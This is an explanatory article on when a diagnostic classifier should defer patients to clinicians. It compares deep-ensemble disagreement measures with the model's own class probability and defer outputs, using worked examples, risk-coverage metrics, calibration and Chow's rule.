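# Deciding Which Patients a Diagnostic AI Should Defer: Deep-Ensemble Uncertainty Compared with the Model's Own Output

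## What deferral is and how it is judged

A diagnostic classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in data about a patient, such as a chest x-ray or the text of a discharge summary, and assigns the patient one of a fixed set of diagnoses. The set may contain only two entries, disease present and disease absent. Most classifiers return a class probability between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis, and these probabilities add up to 1. The diagnosis with the highest probability is the predicted class, and its probability is the maximum class probability. For example, a network might return 0.93 for a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.07 for none for one patient, and 0.55 and 0.45 for the next. A classifier that must diagnose every patient would predict an effusion for both.

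A diagnostic AI that can defer diagnoses some patients and passes the rest, without a diagnosis, to a clinician. The patients it diagnoses are called retained patients, and their share of all patients is the coverage. The share it passes on is the deferral rate. Researchers have studied the general problem, mostly under the name selective classification, since C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957.

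*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes two parts of such a system: a classifier that produces the diagnosis and a selection function that determines whether the diagnosis goes out. In practice the selection function is nearly always a confidence score with a threshold, and patients who score below the threshold go to the clinician. The score can be the maximum class probability or an extra "defer" answer that a network learns to give. It can also come from a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, by averaging their predictions or measuring their disagreement. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compares ensemble signals with a defer answer on hospital records and chest x-rays.

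### Three reasons to hand a patient over

A patient may be a good candidate for deferral because the model is likely to be wrong, because the patient is unlike those in the training data, or because a clinician would do better. A patient can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Likely error is different from unfamiliarity. A faint effusion on an ordinary film is hard to call even though it is typical of the training data. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell trucks from cars, which may label a dog a truck with high confidence if the dog happens to match the features that separate the two. The network's probabilities reflect uncertainty about which known label fits, so they cannot be relied on to flag an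 input that fits none. The network's internal features may not reveal the unfamiliarity either. When Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard measure of distance from the training features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Methods built to spot unfamiliar inputs do not reliably spot a model's errors either. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which these methods generally fell short at detecting errors.

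Whether deferral helps also depends on the clinician's accuracy. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a patient and the clinician has a 60% chance, deferral makes things worse despite the model's uncertainty. Deferral can also help when the model is fairly certain, for example if its chance of being right is 90% and the clinician's is 99%. Ideally, a system would compare the two chances for each patient, but that requires data on how clinicians perform. Liu and colleagues had no such data, since few public datasets include labels from several experts, and they assumed a constant penalty for every deferral. Their results therefore concern where the model errs and don't show whether a clinician would have done better.

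Lundström and Lindvall (2022), in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, group three different techniques under the heading of triage between human and AI: comparison with the training data, estimates of uncertainty, and learning to defer, which takes the expert's performance into account. Their purposes overlap, but a hospital that buys one of them should not assume that it has the others.

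### Ten patients

Accuracy, the share of correct diagnoses, is the obvious yardstick for a classifier and often a poor one. If 20 patients in 1,000 are sick, a program that calls everybody healthy is 98% accurate and misses every case. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) makes the same point about selective classifiers: accuracy alone often fails when one class is much larger than the other. Medicine therefore splits it in two. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model calls sick, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls healthy. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of "sick" verdicts that are right:

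$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here TP is the number of sick patients correctly identified, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of missed cases. The formula does not include healthy patients who were correctly cleared, so F1 changes if the classes are swapped and "healthy" is treated as "positive".

The table below shows ten invented patients, five sick and five healthy, with one diagnosis for each. The last two columns give the same ten confidence values for these diagnoses, but in a different order.

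| Patient | True state | Model's diagnosis | Correct | Confidence, ranking 1 | Confidence, ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sick | sick | yes | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| B | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| C | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| D | sick | sick | yes | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| E | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| F | sick | healthy | no | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| G | healthy | healthy | yes | 0.74 | 0.58 |
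| H | sick | sick | yes | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| I | healthy | sick | no | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| J | sick | healthy | no | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Without deferral, the model's error rate is 3 in 10, its sensitivity is 3 in 5, its specificity is 4 in 5, and its F1 is 0.67.

Under ranking 1, the three patients with the lowest confidence are H, I and J. Deferring them removes two of the three errors and leaves one among the seven retained patients, an error rate of 14%. Under ranking 2, the three are E, G and H, all of whom the model diagnosed correctly. Deferring them leaves all three errors among the seven retained patients, and the error rate rises to 43%. Accuracy over all ten patients and the deferral rate are the same in both cases, but deferral removes only the errors that the confidence score ranks lowest.

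A deferral rate of 30% is one choice among many. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the retained against the coverage, for every possible threshold, and the area under that curve (AURC) compresses it into one number, where lower is better. For a finite group, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) reads the area as a plain average of the error rates at equally spaced coverages. Keep the most confident patient, then the top two, and so on up to all *n*, and write $e_i$ for the number of errors among the top *i*:

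$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i}{i}$$

Ranking 1 gives 0.096 and ranking 2 gives 0.350. The best possible ordering, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 0.065. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes of its baseline, deferring in random order leaves the error rate, on average, at its overall value at every coverage. Random deferral would therefore score about 0.30 here, which is better than ranking 2.

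A known defect of AURC is how heavily it weights mistakes on the most confident patients. A mistake on the most confident patient enters every term of the sum, including the early ones, where the denominator is small. With ten patients, it adds 0.293 to the total, while a mistake on the least confident patient adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard this weighting as excessive and show that it can reverse a comparison. On a standard set of small photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors, because the better method had made a few mistakes at very high confidence, several of them on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

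Traub and colleagues' alternative, AUGRC, divides the retained errors by the number of all patients instead of the number retained. In the example, a top-ranked mistake then counts ten times as much as a bottom-ranked one, compared with 29 times under AURC. When Traub and colleagues switched measures in a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the three best scores changed on five of the datasets. AURC is still more common, but a small difference in AURC deserves some suspicion where the labels are noisy.

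### Ranking and calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the cases to which it gives 0.9 turn out correct. Calibration is different from ranking. If the ten confidences under ranking 1 were all far too high or all far too low but stayed in the same order, the same three patients would go to the clinician.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found that averaging two networks improved AURC but worsened calibration. They trained networks of different design to sort 917 images of cervical cells into normal and abnormal, and compared the better one with the average of both. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the average, a difference that was not statistically significant. AURC fell by half, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and was lower in all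 five rounds of cross-validation. However, the typical gap between the model's confidence and its observed accuracy was 0.034 for the average, compared with 0.025 for the single network.

In the most striking result, the average could retain 72.8% of the images before its first error, and the single network only 18.3%. The agreement of the five rounds is better evidence, because a single odd or mislabelled cell can greatly change the point at which the first error occurs.

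This distinction matters because Liu and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that deferring below a probability threshold is problematic when deep networks are poorly calibrated. This is a good objection to a rule such as "defer everyone under 0.9", which relies on accurate probabilities. It is much weaker if the hospital sets the threshold to defer, say, 30% of patients, because then only the patients' ranking matters. With two diagnoses, the usual correction for calibration (dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant) leaves that ranking unchanged. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, formally breaks down where selective classifiers lose accuracy and concludes more generally that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

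### Why a score for the retained patients can mislead

A system can score well on the patients it retains by retaining very few. Under ranking 1, a system that kept only patient A would have an error rate of zero and a deferral rate of 90%. Liu and colleagues also report an "F1 Overall", which covers all patients but assumes that clinicians diagnose every deferred patient correctly, so a system that deferred everyone would score a perfect 1.

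Deferral also changes who is left. For pleural effusion, Liu and colleagues' method, LDU (learning to defer with uncertainty), reached an F1 of 0.998 at one setting while deferring 82% of patients. They give an accuracy of 0.997 for the remaining 18%, with a sensitivity of 0.970 and a specificity of 1.000. Those figures pin down the share of sick patients among the retained, *p*, because accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the two groups:

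$$0.997 = 0.970\,p + 1.000\,(1-p)$$

So *p* is about 10%. In the full dataset it was roughly half, because the researchers had trimmed the larger group to balance the two. At deferral rates of 78%, 74% and 70%, the same calculation gives about 22%, 33% and 40%, though rounding in the published figures could put these off by up to ten percentage points. As the system deferred more, healthy x-rays made up more of those it kept, and it passed on more of the ones showing effusion. Clearing healthy x-rays reliably may be useful, but it is a narrower task than a score of 0.998 for diagnosing effusion would suggest.

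A high F1 can hide missed disease, depending on which class is treated as positive. On pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the comparison method without ensemble information deferred 75% of patients to a clinician. On the rest, it had an F1 of 0.84 but a sensitivity of 0.42, meaning it missed more than half of the patients with the disease. With that sensitivity, the F1 for the sick class could not exceed 0.59, even with no false alarms. The published 0.84 instead matches the F1 for the *healthy* class calculated from the reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

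Radiologists have long faced a similar problem with unreadable scans. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, which covers candidates for heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were not evaluable. Accuracy was 87% when these vessels were excluded and 66% when they were included. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against dropping such cases. It recommends reporting positive, negative and indeterminate results separately, and counting the indeterminate ones as errors in a conservative analysis. Counting deferred patients as errors would be too harsh, since a clinician still diagnoses them, but the three-way report also works well for deferral. Under ranking 1, of five sick patients the model found two, missed one and deferred two; of five healthy patients it cleared four and deferred one. Reporting results this way lets readers distinguish a change in the mix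 of patients from an improvement in diagnosis.

### A fair comparison

One can compare deferral signals by fixing the error rate and seeing which signal lets the model keep more patients, or by fixing the coverage and seeing which leaves fewer errors. Liu and colleagues compare their methods at a fixed F1. For pleural effusion, for instance, they report that at an F1 of 0.96 LDU deferred 36% of patients, while the method without ensemble information deferred 69%. The two methods keep different groups of patients, so equal F1 scores need not mean equal performance, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to the mix of patients.

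Fixing the deferral rate gives a cleaner comparison because clinicians receive the same number of patients under either signal, and the remaining errors can be counted as a share of all patients. To do this, one chooses each signal's threshold on a separate set of patients, at the confidence value below which the desired share falls, and then checks the deferral rate on new patients. The ensemble and the model's own output can then be compared by how many errors each leaves among the patients no clinician will see, and how harmful those errors are.

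AURC treats a missed cancer and a false alarm alike, so the evaluation also has to account for harm. In Albzour and Lam's study, before any deferral, the average of two networks made 25 errors (14 missed abnormal images and 11 false alarms), while the single network made 31 (10 missed abnormal images and 21 false alarms). If a missed abnormality is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is in cancer screening, the average is more harmful at full coverage despite making fewer errors.

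## Deferring on the model's own output

A single trained network can provide three deferral signals: the diagnosis it predicts, the probability it assigns to that diagnosis, and an explicit "defer" answer if it was trained to give one.

A rule based only on the predicted diagnosis must treat all patients with the same prediction alike. With two diagnoses, it can defer all the predicted positives, all the predicted negatives, everyone or no one. Among the ten invented patients above, the model predicts that four are sick (A, D, H and I). Deferring those four removes one false alarm but leaves both missed cases, F and J, among the six retained patients. Every remaining error is a missed case because all the retained patients were predicted healthy. Deferring the predicted positives also fixes the deferral rate at 40%, so a hospital whose clinicians have time for only 20% of patients could not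 use the rule.

The maximum class probability separates patients who share a prediction. The last layer of a network computes a raw number for each diagnosis, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The signal for deferral is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, called the maximum softmax probability or softmax response. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, call it the natural baseline for selective classification. It requires no extra computation, and a hospital can reach almost any deferral rate by moving the threshold, without retraining the network.

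A defer class is an extra output alongside the diagnoses, so a network for two diagnoses has three outputs. The patient goes to a clinician when the defer output is the largest, or when it passes a threshold. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known designs. Deep Gamblers trains the network to divide its probability between the diagnoses and a reserve, as a gambler might bet part of a stake and keep the rest whatever the outcome. SelectiveNet, a related design, leaves the diagnosis outputs unchanged and adds a separate score between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. In both designs, the network learns when to defer from its training objective, which a later section explains.

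### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a threshold on the maximum class probability is the best possible policy. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and deferral costs *c* for every patient. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the true probability that a patient with data *x* has diagnosis *k*. Giving diagnosis *k* then costs $1-\eta_k(x)$ on average, so the cheapest diagnosis is the most probable one. Deferral is cheaper still when

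$$1-\max_k \eta_k(x) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_k \eta_k(x) < 1-c.$$

One patient's decision does not affect another's, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each patient gives the lowest total loss. The deferral loss *c* has to account for the clinician's time and mistakes. With two diagnoses, the maximum probability never falls below 0.5, so the rule never defers if *c* is 0.5 or more.

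If *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. The model diagnoses a patient with a 93% chance of an effusion, because the expected loss from an error is 0.07, which is less than *c*. It defers a patient with a 55% chance to the clinician, because the expected loss from diagnosing would be 0.45.

So far, a missed disease and a false alarm have counted as equally bad. If a missed disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the expected loss is 10*p* for calling a patient healthy, where *p* is the probability of disease, and 1 − *p* for calling the patient sick. With the loss from deferring, *c*, still at 0.1, the model should call a patient sick when *p* is at least 0.9, healthy when *p* is at most 0.01, and defer everyone in between.

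| Probability of disease | Equal costs: cheapest diagnosis and its cost | Decision | Missed disease costs 10: cheapest diagnosis and its cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | sick, 0.07 | diagnose | sick, 0.07 | diagnose |
| 0.55 | sick, 0.45 | defer | sick, 0.45 | defer |
| 0.07 | healthy, 0.07 | diagnose | healthy, 0.70 | defer |
| 0.005 | healthy, 0.005 | diagnose | healthy, 0.05 | diagnose |

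The patients in the first and third rows have the same maximum class probability, 0.93, but under unequal costs one should be deferred and the other should not. The model now needs two thresholds, a probability of at least 0.90 to call someone sick and 0.99 to call someone healthy. Unequal costs also change which patients should be deferred first. If the clinician has time for only one patient, it should be the one with a 7% chance of disease, because the model's diagnosis has an expected cost of 0.70 for that patient and 0.45 for the patient with a 55% chance. Ranking by maximum class probability would select the patient at 55% instead.

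### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Chow's rule uses true probabilities, but a network only estimates them. An overconfident network's estimates are higher than its actual accuracy. If its predictions at 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 keeps patients whom Chow's rule would have deferred.

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibrated probabilities. It divides all the logits by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. The developer chooses the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the true labels on cases kept out of training. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The largest logit stays the largest at any temperature, so no diagnosis changes.

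Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained two kinds of network to sort brain MRI images into three tumour types and no tumour. Both were underconfident, which is a less familiar problem than overconfidence. The cause may be label smoothing, which trains a network towards less than full certainty. Without changing accuracy, an average temperature of 0.62 cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.066 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other.

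With two diagnoses, temperature scaling cannot alter the order in which patients are deferred either. Let *d* be the gap between a patient's two logits. The maximum class probability is then

$$\max_k p_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}},$$

which rises with *d* whatever the temperature. Three patients with gaps of 4, 2 and 1 get 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73 at a temperature of 1, and 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62 at a temperature of 2. A fixed threshold of 0.9 defers two of them in the first case and all three in the second, so the hospital has to move the threshold when the scale changes. (The equivalent of 0.9 at the higher temperature is 0.75.) But a hospital that defers one patient in three will defer the patient with the gap of 1 at either temperature.

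Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model's probabilities rank patients usefully. A model that gave every patient's diagnosis a probability of 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would be useless for choosing which patients to defer.

### The objection from poor calibration

Liu and colleagues tested only tasks with two diagnoses, so temperature scaling would not have changed which patients are deferred at a given rate. Their objection that deep networks are poorly calibrated therefore does not rule out the class probability as a signal for deferral. Their comparison did not require calibrated probabilities either. For direct triage (DT), which defers on ensemble disagreement, they varied the threshold and recorded the F1 and the deferral rate at each setting, and they could have done the same with the class probability. They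 did not test it, so their results cannot show that it does worse than LDU.

Their closest evidence on deferring by class probability comes from a different quantity, which they call ensemble entropy. They also tried triage by this quantity and found no gain in F1, which they attributed to overconfident networks that gave low entropy to both right and wrong diagnoses. Class probability would have a serious problem if it also failed to rank wrong diagnoses as less certain than right ones, but it may not share this failure. Their published formula sums $-P\log P$ over the members of the ensemble, where *P* is each member's probability of disease. A member at 0.1 contributes 0.23 and a member at 0.9 contributes 0.09, although the two are equally sure of their diagnoses. Triage by this sum can therefore fail where triage by the maximum class probability would not.

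Even with two diagnoses, miscalibration can change which patients are deferred, for example when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the table above, the patient with a 7% chance of disease should go to the clinician before the patient with a 55% chance. If a temperature of 0.5 were the right correction, those probabilities would become 0.6% and 60%, the expected harms would become 0.06 and 0.40, and the order would reverse. A hospital that ranks patients by expected harm therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities.

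Another problem arises when disease is rarer in use than in training. For myocardial infarction (heart attack), Liu and colleagues started with 6,183 discharge summaries from patients with the condition and 51,093 from patients without it, then cut the second group to 7,622. A network trained on the trimmed data learns that infarction is common. If the trimming was random, correcting for it means multiplying the odds of infarction by 7,622/51,093, or about 0.15. Suppose the network gives one patient an 80% chance of infarction and another 20%, so that both diagnoses have a confidence of 0.80. After the correction, the chances are 37% and 4%. The first patient's diagnosis changes to "no infarction" with a confidence of 0.63, while the second patient's confidence rises to 0.96. No temperature can produce this change, because the correction lowers confidence in one diagnosis and raises it in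 the other. The problem would not have appeared in Liu and colleagues' tests if they also tested on trimmed data, but it would appear in a hospital with the original mix of patients.

Overconfidence can also erase the order of patients through rounding. Patients tie if their probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer stores them all as exactly 1. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, measured the effect on CAMELYON, a set of tissue images with and without tumour. They used a vision transformer, a type of image network that often gives very high probabilities. Storing its probabilities at 16-bit precision caused rounding in 82% of cases, and AURC was 0.0047, compared with 0.0010 at 32-bit or 64-bit precision. On some sets of everyday photographs, even the usual 32 bits were too few. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing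 the softmax at 64-bit precision or dividing the logits by a temperature first. Ranking patients by the logit gap *d* would also avoid the problem.

With three or more diagnoses, temperature scaling can change how patients rank by maximum probability. For example, if one patient's probabilities are 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01 and another's are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the first patient has the higher maximum. At a temperature of 0.5, the maxima become 0.59 and 0.67, so the second patient ranks higher. This happens because sharpening raises the maximum most when no other diagnosis has a probability close to it.

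Cattelan and Silva measured how much this matters across 84 ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tuned various corrections, each recalculating confidence from the logits, on 5,000 images and tested them on 45,000. To compare networks of different accuracy, they rescaled AURC so that a perfect ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. For 58 of the 84 networks, at least one correction clearly improved on the maximum class probability. The worst case they examined closely, a large and accurate network, scored 0.44 uncorrected, 0.35 with a temperature chosen for calibration, and 0.20 with a temperature chosen directly for AURC. It scored 0.17 with a formula that skips the softmax and divides the largest logit by a measure of the overall size of the logits. An older, less accurate network scored 0.18 uncorrected, and nothing they tried improved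 it noticeably.

So the class probability can be a poor signal for deferral even in a good network, and better calibration recovers only part of the loss. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* also criticizes softmax-based scores for being sensitive to the scale of the logits, and proposes scores computed from the raw logits instead. Much of this problem is specific to tasks with many classes. With two diagnoses, the simplest raw-logit score, the gap between the top two logits, ranks patients in the same order as the maximum class probability.

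### Comparisons with other confidence scores

Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest test of the class probability as a signal. Researchers in several fields had proposed confidence scores for much the same purpose but compared them only with scores from their own field. Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare all these scores on six image datasets, with two types of network. The test images included some like those in training, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of a known class and entirely new classes. They concluded that no method from the literature beat the simple softmax baseline across this whole range. The softmax scores were best or close to best everywhere except on new classes.

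The table gives some of their results for the conventional (convolutional) networks, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. Dropout averaging runs the same network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. The reserve score is the defer output of Deep Gamblers. ConfidNet is an extension to the classifier, trained to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

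| Test images | Maximum class probability | With dropout averaging | Reserve score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 101 | 143 |
| Everyday photographs (BREEDS) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 11.0 | 8.30 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 70.2 | 67.0 | 89.8 | 72.7 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.39 | 5.32 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 5.68 | 4.81 |
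| Tissue images (CAMELYON) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 4.08 | 5.04 |
| Tissue images, shifted test set | 143 | 151 | 218 | 132 |

Jaeger and colleagues also count the dropout-averaged version as a softmax baseline, and it had the lowest AURC of these four scores on all five non-medical datasets. It also beat the single-pass probability on all six datasets when the test images resembled the training images. The headline finding is therefore partly about averaged probabilities, which is relevant to deep ensembles because they also average. Some of the narrower gaps, such as those on house numbers, are small enough for the AURC weighting problem that Traub and colleagues describe to matter.

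The tissue images are the only medical data in the comparison, and the general finding holds least well for them. Both trained scores did at least twice as well there as the maximum class probability. For Deep Gamblers, most of this advantage seems to come from the training's effect on the whole network. When Jaeger and colleagues ignored the reserve score and used the same network's class probabilities, with dropout averaging, AURC was 4.30, against 4.08 for the reserve score. On the shifted test set, the reserve score was much worse than an ordinary network's class probability. ConfidNet stayed ahead of the class probability there, but its lead shrank to 132 against 143. Results on this dataset varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of their usual five, so a hospital should test these scores on its own images before choosing.

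### The defer class against the class probability

In theory, a defer class should add little when every deferral carries the same penalty. Chow's rule then depends only on the class probabilities, so a perfectly trained defer class would defer the same patients as a threshold on perfect probabilities. A defer class is more useful when the penalty varies, for example because clinicians are better at some kinds of case than others. It can also help when the classifier is too crude for its output to show where it goes wrong. Liu and colleagues make this argument for a related method that learns a separate rejection function. They describe it as effective when no simple function of the predicted diagnoses identifies the right patients to defer.

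Early results favoured the defer class. In *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020), a network with an abstention class had an error rate of 1.93% on small photographs at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for an ordinary network thresholded on its class probability. The abstaining network was also the better classifier, with an error rate of 6.05% against 6.79% with no deferral, but that does not explain the whole gap. By these figures, deferring a tenth of the images removed about 71% of the abstaining network's errors and about 62% of the ordinary network's. However, the two networks were trained differently, so the comparison cannot separate the quality of the defer output from the effect of the new training method on the class probabilities.

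Separating them requires one network and two rankings. Mishra and colleagues trained SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, ranked the test images by each network's trained score, then set that score aside and ranked the same images by maximum class probability. Earlier researchers had found that the class probability did better in such a test. Mishra and colleagues' error rates at 50% coverage mostly agree:

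| Dataset | Method | Ranked by the trained score | Ranked by class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SelectiveNet | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep Gamblers | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | SelectiveNet | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Deep Gamblers | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars | SelectiveNet | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Stanford Cars | Deep Gamblers | 21.8% | 14.4% |

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, deferring the half of the images with the highest Deep Gamblers defer output only reduced the error rate on the rest from 20.8% to 18.9%. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs, the defer output sometimes did better than the class probability. When 10% of the images were deferred, for instance, the error rate was 33.4% with the defer output and 34.2% with the class probability.

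Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weakness to its training data. Its score is meant to identify the images the network gets wrong, but a large network eventually gets nearly all its training images right. That leaves few mistakes to train the score on, and the images the network will later misclassify look easy. Sharma had a similar problem with the brain MRI images. An extra output trained to report confidence soon gave almost the same value for every image, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. This happened in an early version of the project, and Sharma reports no figures for it.

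The most successful trained score here works partly because it imitates the maximum class probability, the signal it was meant to replace. Mishra and colleagues' own method adds a penalty during training whenever SelectiveNet's score differs from that probability. On ImageNet-100, the resulting score beat the same network's class probability at every coverage from 20% to 90%, with an error rate of 3.3% against 5.6% at half coverage. On Stanford Cars the two were nearly level at half coverage, and on CIFAR-100 the class probability generally remained ahead.

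Mishra and colleagues' datasets all contain ordinary photographs in many classes, so their numbers do not transfer directly to a two-way diagnosis, but the same test would be easy to run on medical data. LD, Liu and colleagues' comparison method without ensemble information, is a network with two diagnostic outputs and a defer output. One could ignore the defer output, rescale the two diagnostic probabilities to add up to 1, and rank patients by the larger one. This would show whether LD's high deferral rates come from a poor classifier or a poor defer output. Liu and colleagues do not report that ranking, so it is unclear how much of LDU's advantage over LD a simple probability threshold could have matched.

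## What a deep ensemble measures

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced the standard method for building a deep ensemble. A developer trains one network design several times for the same task. Each trained copy, or member, starts from its own random weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and goes through the training examples in its own random order. The members don't interact, so they can train in parallel. For each new patient, the system runs every member and averages their class probabilities. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest five members as a default.

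Every member trains on the full dataset. Many older ensembles, particularly those made of decision trees, instead trained each member on a random resample of the data so that the members would differ. A resample of *N* examples, drawn with replacement, misses any given example with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%, so each member trains on only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their neural networks perform worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the data made the members differ enough.

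### Why the members differ

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training data. When data are limited, many settings of the weights fit them about equally well. If the error is pictured as the height of a landscape with many valleys, or basins, training moves the weights downhill from a random starting point. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes how ensemble members with different starting points usually end up in different basins.

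Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, if two units in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights change but the output does not. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared predictions as well as weights, using networks that were 64% to 90% accurate at sorting small photographs into ten classes. Copies of a network saved at different points in one training run mostly predicted the same labels. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more often, although their accuracy was similar.

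Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network in four ways, including switching off random units. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original network. Networks trained from separate starts combined accuracy and variety better, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

In a chest x-ray task, one member might rely mostly on the blunted corner at the base of the lung and another on general haziness. Both could do well on the training images, where the two signs usually occur together, but give different answers for a patient who has only one.

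### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data. If a blurred film fits an effusion and a healthy lung equally well, training on more patients will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. A network trained on very few patients with an unusual form of a disease may not have learned which features of the film matter.

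A deep ensemble can be used to estimate separately how ambiguous a patient's case is and how uncertain we are about which model is right. Its members are a sample of the models that fit the training data. If they all give a patient a 55% chance of disease, the case looks ambiguous under all of them. If some give 5% and others 95%, the training data do not determine which model is right for this patient.

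To put numbers on this, suppose there are *M* members, and write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member *m* gives to diagnosis *k*. The ensemble average is

$$\bar p_k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_{m,k}.$$

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the diagnoses:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

It is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. With two diagnoses its highest value is 0.693, at 50% each. (The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm.) Mutual information is the entropy of the ensemble average minus the average entropy of the members:

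$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

The mutual information between the diagnosis and the ensemble member is how much the uncertainty about the diagnosis would fall, on average, if one knew which member to believe. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers commonly interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

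Variance and vote entropy also measure disagreement. With two diagnoses, let $q_m$ be member *m*'s probability of disease and $\bar q$ the average of these. The variance is

$$V=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m-\bar q)^2.$$

Vote entropy uses only each member's predicted class. If $v_k$ is the share of members that predict diagnosis *k*, it equals

$$H(v)=-\sum_k v_k\ln v_k.$$

Liu and colleagues call this diagnostic entropy and use it for direct triage (DT).

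### Three patients and five members

The table applies these formulas to three invented patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities of disease | 0.55 five times | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.75 | 0.99 four times, 0.04 |
| Ensemble average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.500 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.688 | 0.271 | 0.078 |
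| Mutual information | 0 | 0.417 | 0.422 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.172 | 0.144 |
| Vote entropy | 0 | 0.673 | 0.500 |

Patients A and B have the same ensemble average, so a threshold on the average treats them alike. However, the members agree completely about A and disagree sharply about B, and only the measures of disagreement capture this difference.

A and C change order depending on which signal is used. If the clinician has time for only one of them, deferral based on the ensemble average selects A, whose predicted diagnosis has a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.80 for C. Deferral based on any of the three measures of disagreement selects C. The fifth member's 0.04 may be a useful warning or just a poor prediction, depending on how often such outliers turn out to be right, which can't be determined from one patient.

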